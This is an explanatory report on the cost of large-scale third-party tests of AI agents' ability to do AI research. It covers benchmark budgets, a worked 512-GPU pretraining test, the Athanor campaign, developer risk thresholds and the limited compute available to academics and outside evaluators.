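# Compute and access barriers to large-scale tests of AI research ability by third parties

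## What a large-scale test of AI research ability is

An AI research test measures how well an AI agent does AI research and development: writing training code, choosing data, running experiments and deciding what to try next. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests on their own systems. Third parties, meaning evaluators, academic groups and public bodies that did not develop the model, also run them. Developers and third parties work with very different hardware. Frontier research occupies large computing clusters for days or weeks, while a public test usually gives the agent one to eight chips for some hours.

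A language model by itself only reads and writes text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools (such as a shell and a code editor), a memory and instructions, and lets it work through many steps. Evaluators then give the agent a task, a computer and a time limit, and often a token budget, which caps how much text the model may read and write. One complete attempt at a task is called a run.

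AIRS-Bench, a public test from 2026, is typical in scale. Its 20 tasks come from published machine-learning papers, in fields from language modelling to bioinformatics. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) explains that the agent receives training data, test inputs and 24 hours on a single H200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, but no starter code. In training-in-the-loop tests like this one, an agent has to train models to make progress, so every run uses chip time. The scoring scale is set by two results, the worst that any agent produced and the best published. It is logarithmic in the distance from the best possible score, s_opt, so a result s counts as −log₁₀|s − s_opt|. On a task that measures accuracy, going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore earns as much as going from 99 to 99.9, because each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining error.

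The best published result is a rough measure of human skill, since the people who produced it had their own hardware and deadlines. A human baseline is a stricter measure, in which experts attempt the same task under the same conditions as the agent, as they did for RE-Bench, a typical small test of seven research-engineering problems. In early 2025, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy called for new tests with tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more.

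Chance also affects scores. In *ResearchGym* (2026), another test that fits on a single chip, one agent run beat the human reference solution on a task from a paper that a leading machine-learning conference had singled out in 2025. However, agents did not reach that level reliably. Evaluators therefore repeat runs under the same conditions to see how much the score varies by chance. Each repeat of a large test requires the whole cluster again, rather than the one more day on a single chip that a small test needs.

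### Chips, nodes and clusters

The chip is a graphics processor, or GPU, which performs huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. A language model is trained in a long series of steps. In each step, the model predicts some text, and the software measures the errors and slightly adjusts every one of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so the steps must run in order, and multiple GPUs can share only the work within a step.

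GPUs often have to share a training job because the model does not fit on one. A standard training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1,120 gigabytes, which would nearly fill eight H200s, at 141 gigabytes each, before any text went in. One server, or node, usually holds eight GPUs. Anything bigger needs a cluster, which is many nodes joined by a very fast network. The GPUs exchange corrections over this network at every step, and the slowest one holds up all the others. Five hundred GPUs scattered over the internet are therefore much less effective for this kind of training than five hundred in one hall.

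People who plan such work measure compute in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour. Frontier training runs need a great many. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. If an H200 GPU sustains about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable estimate for well-tuned training, 10²⁶ operations would take one H200 nearly 8,000 years and 50,000 of them about two months. The experiments that lead up to such a run are far smaller, but they cannot all be tiny, because a change that improves a small model may not help a large one, or may harm it. Researchers therefore test changes at increasing sizes.

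### Why outsiders' results matter

Developers have attached duties to AI that speeds up AI research, and for the most part they decide for themselves when those duties begin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, is an example. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it takes to mean within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and that has two conditions:

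1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to advance at double the earlier rate. The doubling must hold against the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and also against the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
2. It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity, so that the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring still greater acceleration.

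If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from its public Risk Report that an outside reader could not judge the conclusions, the company must obtain a full review from at least one external reviewer. Anthropic has also committed that, if it has a model past the threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.

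Yet the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on the risk assessment, and their company has an obvious commercial interest in the answer. Informed outsiders can reach a different view. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Governments also have a stake. Open Philanthropy expects AI systems to be better at AI research than at other kinds, so skill at AI research would be an early indicator of skill at research in biology, chemistry or weapons development.

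### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An agent that tunes a small model expertly may be unable to manage an experiment on 500 GPUs, and a company whose agents can do both may not be advancing any faster. Claims about small-scale skill, large-scale skill and company progress each need separate evidence, but arguments about automated research often move from one to the next without it.

Small benchmarks provide good evidence of whether an agent can do a small research task. A program checks the result, so anyone with a few GPUs can repeat the measurement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite cases where agents have already beaten human experts at narrow jobs, such as speeding up the training of a model the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. They also note that automatic checking limits a test to work that a metric chosen in advance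 can capture.

Evaluators learn whether an agent can run large experiments by giving it large experiments, and there is little public evidence from such tests. Kirgis and colleagues ran a partial test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and a supply of GPU time for each, and had the papers' authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering and used hundreds of GPU-hours without trouble, but the graders rejected both of the agents' papers for weak experiments and poor judgement. A rerun of one question with a different model and scaffold failed in much the same way. The sample is tiny, and the main model, Claude Opus 4.8, is no longer among the strongest. More importantly for the question of scale, a cluster of 512 GPUs gets through hundreds of GPU-hours in about an hour.

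No test of an agent can establish that a company's research is speeding up. That requires records from inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes such records, including how much of the research AI performs and how the company allocates its computing power. A single indicator can mislead. For example, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but coding is only part of research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers from this figure that coding agents have at least doubled what a researcher there gets done, provided the new code is as good and concise as the old.

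Self-reports are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw reasons to doubt the size of these answers. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Controlled experiments have problems too. In one, 30 to 50 per cent of the developers told METR (2026) that they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the experiment was missing tasks on which AI probably helped most.

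A clear speed-up in AI progress may come from a new technique rather than from automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That possibility is why Anthropic's threshold has its second condition, and why METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put progress there at about twice the previous year's pace, had to address causes as well as speed.

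Speeding up researchers can speed up AI progress by a smaller factor. In an example in Anthropic's policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

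*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes better algorithms to researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery rises with the square root of each, tripling the pace with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten as the easy ideas run out, but calls the figure very uncertain. If experiments tightly limit research, an agent's skill in using a cluster's time well matters more than its speed at writing code, and one-GPU tests barely measure that skill.

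### The worked test

In a large-scale test, evaluators might give a team of agents a pretraining recipe, which is the code, data mixture, model design and settings for the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The agents would also get a pool of text and 64 eight-GPU nodes for one week, or 86,016 GPU-hours (512 GPUs for 168 hours). Their task would be to improve the recipe so that the same amount of training compute produces a better model. Within those limits, they would decide how to divide the week.

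| Hours | Work | GPUs per run | Hours per run | Training runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Start the cluster, reproduce the original recipe | varies | varies | a few | 6,144 |
| 12–84 | Small experiments | 8 | 3 | 1,536 | 36,864 |
| 84–132 | Confirmation at larger scale | 64 | 12 | 32 | 24,576 |
| 132–168 | Training with the final recipe | 512 | 36 | 1 | 18,432 |

Two rules of thumb convert these hours into model sizes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a common choice is to train on twenty tokens per parameter. At the speed assumed above, a small experiment trains a model of about half a billion parameters, a confirmation run trains one of 3 billion, and the final run trains one of 15 billion. The whole week uses about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/800 of 10²⁶, so even this test uses much less compute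 than a frontier training run.

In the small experiments, the agents try one change at a time, such as a different learning rate, a stricter data filter, or a new arrangement of layers. Each experiment uses 24 GPU-hours, the same amount AIRS-Bench allows for an entire task. Most changes will do nothing, and among 1,536 results a fair number will look good by chance. The confirmation runs weed those out, along with real gains that fade as the model grows. The agents have only 32 of these runs, and must use some to test the original recipe for comparison and some to test combinations of changes that may interfere with one another. The last run uses every GPU, and the schedule has no room for a second attempt.

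The evaluators then score the result on measures the agents have not seen. The natural measure is pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan explains, measures how well a model compresses text, before later training teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Researchers already use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The evaluators compute it on private text, because agents that had picked winners from 1,500 experiments on a visible text would have partly fitted their recipe to that text. They compute it per byte, because an agent might change how the model splits words into tokens, and then loss per token could not be compared between recipes. If they have also trained the original recipe at several sizes beforehand, they can express the gain as saved compute. A multiplier of 1.3 means the original recipe would need 30 per cent more compute to reach the same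 loss. A human baseline would come from a team of researchers also given a week on the same cluster.

An agent with one GPU for a day has little to allocate. In the worked test, every hour of indecision leaves 512 GPUs idle, which wastes as much compute as 21 complete AIRS-Bench runs use, and a run to confirm one idea takes GPU time from another idea. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied managed their budgets badly. Two finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, having given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. A third, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, spent the same budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

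Long runs on many machines also fail in ways that short ones do not. One faulty GPU can halt all 512. The loss can spike on the second day for no apparent reason, or a node can keep running while returning slightly wrong numbers. To recover, the agents rely on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They have to decide how often to save one, how far back to go after a fault, and whether the hardware or their own recipe caused the problem. One agent in the study repaired four rented GPU machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing, but it had days to spare. If an agent is 30 hours into a 36-hour final run and has to go back to a checkpoint from hour 20, it will have to hand in an unfinished model.

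## Working out what such a test costs

Most of the cost of an AI research test depends on how many runs it has and how much each run uses. One formula covers the whole bill:

> cost = tasks × models × scaffolds × repeats × (GPUs × hours × price per GPU-hour + tokens × price per token) + grading + human baselines + engineering

Multiplying the four factors in front of the bracket gives the number of runs, provided that "repeats" counts every run of a combination, including the first. The bracket gives the cost of one run. An evaluator who compares five models, each in two scaffolds, on ten tasks, with three runs of every combination, needs 300 runs. The GPUs for these cost $9,000 if each run uses one GPU for ten hours at $3 an hour, and about $90 million if each run uses the cluster in the worked test for a week.

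### The terms of the formula

Public tests have between one and 75 tasks. A test with more tasks covers more kinds of research and is less affected by one lucky result. The worked test has a single task, so its result could not show whether an agent is a good researcher or is only good at pretraining recipes. Each additional task of that size would add the full cost of the first.

Models and scaffolds are separate factors because the same model can do much better in one scaffold than in another. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20 per cent in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7 per cent in an open-source one. An evaluator who tries only one scaffold may therefore underrate a model. The choice of scaffold also affects the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the EvalEval Coalition,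 which runs a project for sharing evaluation results, describes a comparison of agent set-ups in which costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33.

Evaluators need to run each task more than once because agents are inconsistent. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models three times each on 36 research and engineering tasks, for a total of 756 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart in their average results but only 0.122 apart when counting each model's best run on every task. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but not every time. An evaluator who ran each task only once would not know whether a result was typical of the model.

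The GPU term counts reserved hours, since a cloud provider charges for a GPU whether or not it is computing. The price depends on the chip and the contract. The EvalEval article assumes $2.50 an hour for an H100, a data-centre chip with less memory than the H200, and $1.50 for the smaller A10. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses $3.49 an hour for a GPU of the H100's class, the median on-demand price across 41 cloud providers in the week of 5 October 2026. Since the $2.50 figure is a round assumption, the gap between it and $3.49 is not good evidence of a price rise.

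Token costs vary even more. At public prices, Li and colleagues paid an average of $3.90 per task for LongCat-2.0 and $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 came within 0.02 of Opus 4.7's best-run score at $16.50 per task. The whole study, including further experiments on scaffolds and on learning from earlier attempts, used about $100,000 of inference (running the models that act as agents). These prices leave out the large discount that providers give on text they have kept in a cache. This discount matters because an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model at every step. In the Athanor experiment, agents read 4.5 billion tokens from the cache and added only 29.8 million to it.

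Grading can be almost free or a major expense. A program can compute a model's loss on private text in minutes. PaperBench has agents replicate published papers and grades the results against 8,316 criteria. A language model does the grading, which costs $66 per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini or about $830 with its larger o1. Checking for cheating adds work, because a person or another model has to read what the agent did as well as score what it produced.

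A human baseline costs the experts' pay plus the hardware they use. Engineering costs cover what must be in place before the first run: the task, the starting code, a sandbox, a scoring system that agents cannot tamper with, and staff to keep the machines running. Published prices usually leave engineering out. The EvalEval article's figures, for example, include GPUs, tokens and grading but not engineering.

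### What public tests cost

The table gives the price of one pass, in which one agent attempts every task once. The figures for the first four tests come from the EvalEval article, but the article's ResearchGym total covers three passes, so it is divided by three here. The costs for MMPostTrainBench are calculated from Athanor's GPU price and the test's maximum running time.

| Test | Tasks | GPUs per run | Hours per run | GPU-hours per pass | Cost per pass |
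|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | 7 | 1–6 H100s | 8 | 56–336 | $140–$840, GPUs only |
| MLE-bench (2024) | 75 | 1 A10 | 24 | 1,800 | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench (2025) | 20 | 1 A10 | 12 | 240 | about $9,500 |
| ResearchGym (2026) | 5 | 1 | 12–24 | up to 120 | $180–$420 |
| PostTrainBench (2026) | 28 | 1 H100 | 10 | 280 | up to $840 for GPUs, up to $910 for tokens |
| MMPostTrainBench (2026) | 8 | 8 | 24 | 1,536 | about $5,400, GPUs only |
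| Athanor (2026) | 1 | 32, in four nodes | 104 | 3,086 | about $11,800 |

RE-Bench and MLE-bench are now mainly of historical interest. Both were sized for the agents of 2024, and the MLE-bench price includes tokens for o1-preview, a model from that year. PaperBench is slightly newer, but its price of $400 in tokens per paper is also based on an old model.

The formula's terms make up very different shares of the cost in MLE-bench and PaperBench. MLE-bench consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. Its GPUs cost 75 × 24 × $1.50 = $2,700, and its 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens cost about $2,800. In PaperBench, the GPUs cost 20 × 12 × $1.50 = $360, while tokens cost $8,000 and grading $1,320. A benchmark's total price is therefore a poor guide to the scale of the research it tests, since PaperBench costs more than MLE-bench but gives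 an agent half as much time per task on the same chip.

PostTrainBench is closer to the work of an AI company. It tests post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw pretrained model into a useful assistant. The agent gets one of four small raw models and one of seven benchmarks, and has ten hours on one H100 to raise the model's score. Each of the 28 combinations costs up to about $30 in GPU time. Tokens for a full pass cost from under $35 to about $910, depending on the agent's model. Cost still limited repeats, so Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents three times, each in its developer's own scaffold, and every other configuration once.

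*MMPostTrainBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a full node and a 30-billion-parameter model that handles images, sound and video. It tested six combinations of model and scaffold on eight tasks, with three runs each. The 144 runs could take up to 192 GPU-hours each, so the total would be at most 27,648 GPU-hours and cost about $96,000 at $3.49 per GPU-hour. In 25 of the 48 pairings of agent and task, the agent made the model worse on average. Every run received a final score, but only one run in three went through the reported integrity audit and the tests for damage to the model's other abilities.

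### Athanor

Athanor is a software environment in which agents do post-training research. Researchers at ByteDance and three American universities built it and used it for a single campaign in 2026. Four agents, all running Claude Opus 5.5, worked as a team for 104 hours, each with its own node of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a raw model with 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, and were told to raise its average score on six tasks as far as possible. The tasks covered mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge, following instructions and acting over many steps.

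The agents could train on public data, on problems they generated and on the output of models they had trained themselves. They could not use any other model as a teacher, and nobody gave them research advice. The environment supplied starter code, ran the training jobs, removed benchmark questions from the data and scored the checkpoints. It also logged every experiment in a record that all four agents could read. To check that the gains were real, Zhou and colleagues kept back a second set of six tasks, which the agents did not know about and which tested the same abilities with different questions.

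The average score rose from 15.9 to 67.3 on the tasks the agents could see and from 9.2 to 48.2 on the hidden ones. Alibaba's own assistant version of the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 66.5 and 47.9. These differences are within the margin of error, so the agents matched the company's release. Alibaba's versions that reason at length before answering did better, with the best scoring 80.5 and 63.0. On the visible tasks, the agents' model led Alibaba's assistant by 14 points in multi-step action but trailed it by 16 in logic.

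All the main methods were already known. The agents fine-tuned the model on public examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They averaged the parameters of one another's models, and finally trained on their models' own shortest correct answers. One agent made a useful change to the reinforcement learning after noticing that its model fell into repetitive loops, and the others adopted it. All four settled on the same main dataset within the first hour and tried few alternatives, perhaps because they were copies of the same model.

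The four nodes were available for 3,315 GPU-hours, and jobs occupied them for 3,086, or 93 per cent. At $3.49 an hour, the occupied time comes to about $10,800. The agents' inference cost $1,074 at list prices, or 9 per cent of a total of about $11,800. Someone who rented the same nodes would also have paid for the unoccupied hours, which adds about $800. The GPUs computed for only about 75 per cent of the available time, partly because some had to wait while others finished long answers. Training took 54 per cent of the available hours, generating text for further training 17 per cent and evaluation 22 per cent, so measurement accounts for a good part of the GPU cost in a test like this.

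Inference was cheap because the agents spent 87 per cent of the campaign waiting for jobs to finish, which uses no tokens. They spent about 9 per cent of it reasoning or using tools. Token costs depend on how many decisions an agent makes and GPU costs on how large its experiments are, so inference should be an even smaller share of the total in a test with larger experiments.

The score also rose more slowly as spending increased. The best score reached about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. After hour 21, every new best model combined training by several agents, so an evaluator who stopped the campaign after one day would have seen little of this teamwork. There was only one campaign, so nobody knows how much of the result was due to chance. Running three would have cost about $35,000.

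Athanor appears to be the largest single run in any public test of AI research ability. *ResearchGym* compares 26 benchmarks, and the most GPU memory it lists is 640 gigabytes, equal to eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, although one entry allows for more. MMPostTrainBench may have used nine times as many GPU-hours as Athanor in total, but spread them over 144 separate runs. In Athanor, each agent trained on its own eight GPUs and passed finished checkpoints to the others, so no training job used more than eight. The last stage of the worked test would train one model on 512 GPUs, 64 times as many.

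### The price of the worked test

One run of the worked test uses 86,016 GPU-hours, which cost about $300,000 at Athanor's price of $3.49 per GPU-hour. An evaluator who tests four models, with three runs each, needs twelve runs, which use more than a million GPU-hours and cost about $3.6 million.

| Price per GPU-hour | One run | Four models, three runs each | Four models, eight runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
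| $2.50 | $215,000 | $2.6 million | $6.9 million |
| $3.49 | $300,000 | $3.6 million | $9.6 million |
| $5.00 | $430,000 | $5.2 million | $13.8 million |

Inference adds little to these totals. Athanor's agents used about $0.35 of inference per GPU-hour, which would come to $30,000 for one run of the worked test. That is probably too high, since the inference needed to decide to start a training job costs the same whether the job uses eight GPUs or 512. Athanor's agents ran 500 jobs and used about $2.15 of inference per job. At that rate, the roughly 1,570 training runs in the worked test would need $3,400 of inference.

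The GPU price matters much more, and $3.49 may be too low. That is an on-demand price, and a training job that spans 64 nodes (512 GPUs) needs a fast network between them, which requires extra network cards, switches and cables. It also needs storage that can feed data to all the nodes and save large checkpoints quickly. The provider must have all 64 nodes free in the same building at once, which means leaving some idle beforehand or turning away other customers, so it may require a contract of a month or more. A long contract often lowers the hourly price, but an evaluator who needs one week and has to pay for four still spends far more, unless someone else can use the other three weeks.

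Reliability is another reason to pay for reserved nodes. During Athanor's 104 hours, the cloud platform took back three of the four nodes, at hours 46, 70 and 94. Each loss interrupted only one agent, for 11 to 69 minutes, and the three together destroyed only 23 GPU-hours of work. At the same rate of one loss per 139 node-hours, a 64-node cluster would lose a node about every two hours, and each loss would halt a training run that uses all of them. Three events are too few for a precise rate, but even one interruption a day would be a serious problem in a 36-hour final run. An evaluator would want nodes that the provider cannot reclaim, and a few spares in case of hardware faults.

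### Repeats, baselines and the full bill

Three runs per model is common but often too few to separate models of similar ability. The top three agents in PostTrainBench averaged 23.2, 21.6 and 21.4 per cent, with standard deviations across runs of 1.8, 1.1 and 2.4 points, so their order could easily be due to chance.

The number of runs an evaluator needs depends on how much results vary. If runs of the same model have a standard deviation of s and each model gets R runs, the difference between two models' averages has a standard error of s × √(2/R). Suppose one model saves compute by a factor of 1.3 in the worked test, another by a factor of 1.2, and s is 0.1. With three runs each, the standard error is 0.08, almost as large as the 0.1 difference between the models. With eight, it falls to 0.05, so the difference is two standard errors, about the usual threshold for taking a result seriously.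 The value of s is a guess, because nobody has published results from a test like this. Even a crude estimate would require at least two runs, which cost $600,000.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* also uses eight runs as its example of a statistically credible design. It calculates that eight runs would raise the cost of one agent's PaperBench result from $9,500 to more than $75,000. The cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares nine models on nine benchmarks, would rise from $40,000 to $320,000. With eight runs, the worked test would cost $9.6 million for four models. Evaluators can cut these costs, but most ways of doing so narrow what the test can measure.

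The main cost of a human baseline depends on the size of the test. RE-Bench's baseline consists of 71 attempts by experts. If each took the full eight hours, the 568 hours of work would cost about $85,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. The GPUs for one agent to go through the whole test cost at most $840, about a hundredth as much. In the worked test, most of the cost is hardware. A team of five researchers, at an assumed $10,000 each for the week, would cost $50,000, and the cluster they need would cost another $300,000. Human teams vary, so one attempt would be weak evidence of what experts can do. Evaluators can reuse a baseline for later models until they change the task or the hardware.

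The evaluators should also set aside GPU time for a full rehearsal, since a flaw in the scoring system could ruin twelve runs at once. To measure how much compute an improved recipe saves, they also need to train the original recipe at several sizes. At least one of these training runs must be larger than the agents' final one, because the original recipe needs more compute to match an improved one. Training the original with half, one and two times the compute of the final run takes 3.5 × 18,432 = 64,512 GPU-hours.

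The following budget for a complete evaluation uses a price of $3.49 per GPU-hour and assumes that three months of an engineer's time costs $100,000. The pay and staffing figures are illustrative.

| Item | Quantity | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 4 models, 3 runs each | 1,032,192 | $3,602,000 |
| Agents' inference | 12 runs | – | $41,000–$360,000 |
| Human baseline | 3 teams of 5 for a week each | 258,048 | $1,051,000 |
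| Rehearsal | 1 full run | 86,016 | $300,000 |
| Original recipe at other sizes | 3 training runs | 64,512 | $225,000 |
| Engineering | 4 engineers for 3 months | – | $400,000 |
| Total | | 1,440,768 | $5.6–5.9 million |

About 60 per cent of this budget pays for the agent runs that produce the headline result. The budget still covers only one task and one scaffold. A second scaffold for each model would add $3.6 million in GPU time.

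### Experiments at frontier scale

A reasonable round number for pricing a large frontier training run is 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan gave this figure as a ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports that a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes post-training. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, since the ceiling applies only to "most" models.

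Such a run takes about 69 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed for the worked test, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and costs about $240 million at $3.49 an hour. The assumed speed is roughly 40 per cent of the maximum that Nvidia quotes for an H100 or H200 in 16-bit arithmetic, the number format used for much training. If well-tuned code reached 50 per cent, the price would fall to about $190 million. Developers that own their chips or rent them for years probably pay less than the on-demand price, so $240 million is an estimate of what an outsider would have to pay, not of what Anthropic spent.

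An experiment at a hundredth of this scale takes about 690,000 GPU-hours and costs $2.4 million. It would train a model of about 90 billion parameters, by the rules of thumb used for the worked test. The worked test's cluster would take eight weeks to run it, and finishing in one week would require more than 4,100 GPUs. If each agent could run ten such experiments, one run of the test would cost $24 million. Testing four models with three runs each would cost $290 million, more than the frontier training run.

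Experiments also tend to use hardware less efficiently than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, attributes this to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. If an agent's experiments averaged 20 per cent of the chips' maximum speed instead of 40, a budget of $2.4 million would buy half as much training. In a test with a fixed number of GPU-hours, inefficiency lowers the agent's score without raising the test's cost. This is fair, because keeping a cluster busy is part of the skill being tested.

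For developers, experiments at these prices are routine. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. For OpenAI, that share includes the runs that produced released models but not the trial runs before them. A test that covers only one final run would therefore miss most of the spending that researchers, human or AI, have to manage.

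More recent figures cover all computing, including the cost of serving customers, so they do not show how much was spent on experiments. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than $100 million a day. At this rate, the company spends the price of the complete evaluation budgeted above in less than an hour and a half, but few outside evaluators could pay for even one run.

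## Why academics and outside evaluators mostly cannot run one

An outsider who wants to run the worked test needs computing power, and money would buy most of it. Money helps less with the other requirements, because developers decide who may test their newest models and for how long, and they keep secret the code and data that would make the task realistic. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish a capacity gap, which more resources can close, from a control gap, which remains because someone else sets the terms.

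One paper examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. For a 2025 test of agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any models. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers, funding and model access behind it were at most partly independent.

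### Computing power

Academics usually work with a handful of GPUs. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could keep four for weeks or use 8 to 16 for days. Most respondents (85 per cent) had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 per cent said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several nodes. On four GPUs as fast as those in the worked test, one run would take almost two and a half years.

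That survey was small, informal and more than two years old, but larger and newer studies have found similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, collected several thousand conference papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 first authors. The median paper used four GPUs. Published GPU counts are probably somewhat low. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the printed number with the first author's own answer, and 46 per cent of these authors had used more GPUs than they printed, while 15 per cent had used fewer.

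*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) covers nearly 14,000 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7 per cent used nine or more GPUs. The median paper's hardware became almost fourteen times as fast between 2020 and 2025, mostly because researchers got newer chips and more often used three to eight at once. The 2025 median equals the top speed of four A100s, a data-centre chip Nvidia introduced in 2020. The cluster in the worked test is about 400 times as fast as that median.

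Some researchers have access to far more GPUs than others. In *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), 15 of 229 respondents had access to 86 per cent of all the GPUs in the survey, although the respondents included people in industry. Leading American universities have campus-wide clusters, typically with a few hundred to a few thousand nodes, according to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025). The whole campus shares these nodes, and not all of them contain GPUs.

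On a shared cluster, researchers submit jobs and wait their turn. A US National Science Foundation workshop report, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), describes significant delays. One respondent to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues sometimes waited two or three days, and another found the queues much longer before conference deadlines. A job that needs 64 nodes at once can wait even longer, because the scheduling software has to keep freed nodes idle until all 64 are available. The complete evaluation would occupy those nodes for about 17 weeks, and few universities would give one project so much of a shared machine.

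Outsiders can avoid the queue by renting computing power, but few can afford to rent on this scale. METR's 2025 spending appears in Impala's profile of the nonprofit, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. Epoch AI lists its larger grants in *Funders*; the two in the table come from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) compares yearly spending on computing research at 146 American universities in the top research category, separating out the states in a federal programme for places that have received little research funding. Companies also donate computing time, and Granted AI's applicant guide, *AI Compute Grants in 2026*, gives the upper limit of Nvidia's academic grants.

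| Source | Amount | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| METR's total spending, 2025 | $8.2 million | about 1.4 complete evaluations |
| Epoch AI's grant for computing, July 2026 | $600,000 | GPU time for two runs |
| Epoch AI's general grant, October 2026 | $22.7 million | about four complete evaluations |
| Top of the usual range in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | $5 million | most of one complete evaluation |
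| Median university, states outside the federal programme | $14.9 million a year | about 2.6 complete evaluations |
| Median university, states in the federal programme | $6.1 million a year | about one complete evaluation |
| Nvidia academic grant, maximum | 30,000 GPU-hours | about a third of one run |

Most of these sums also have to pay for the organisation's other work. Buying one complete evaluation in 2025 would have left METR with less than a third of its spending for salaries and other research. The Nvidia grants go to fields such as robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a test of AI agents might not qualify. The UK AI Security Institute is better placed. The British government launched its forerunner in 2023 with £100 million, which would pay for many such evaluations, but the institute also has to test models for other dangers, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

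Funders would therefore have to treat a large AI research test as a major project, and Coefficient Giving's general grant to Epoch AI suggests that they could. Academics are less likely to get such funding. Allen and Taufer report that the National Science Foundation made about 20 per cent fewer new grants in the 2025 financial year than in the year before, and that the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent.

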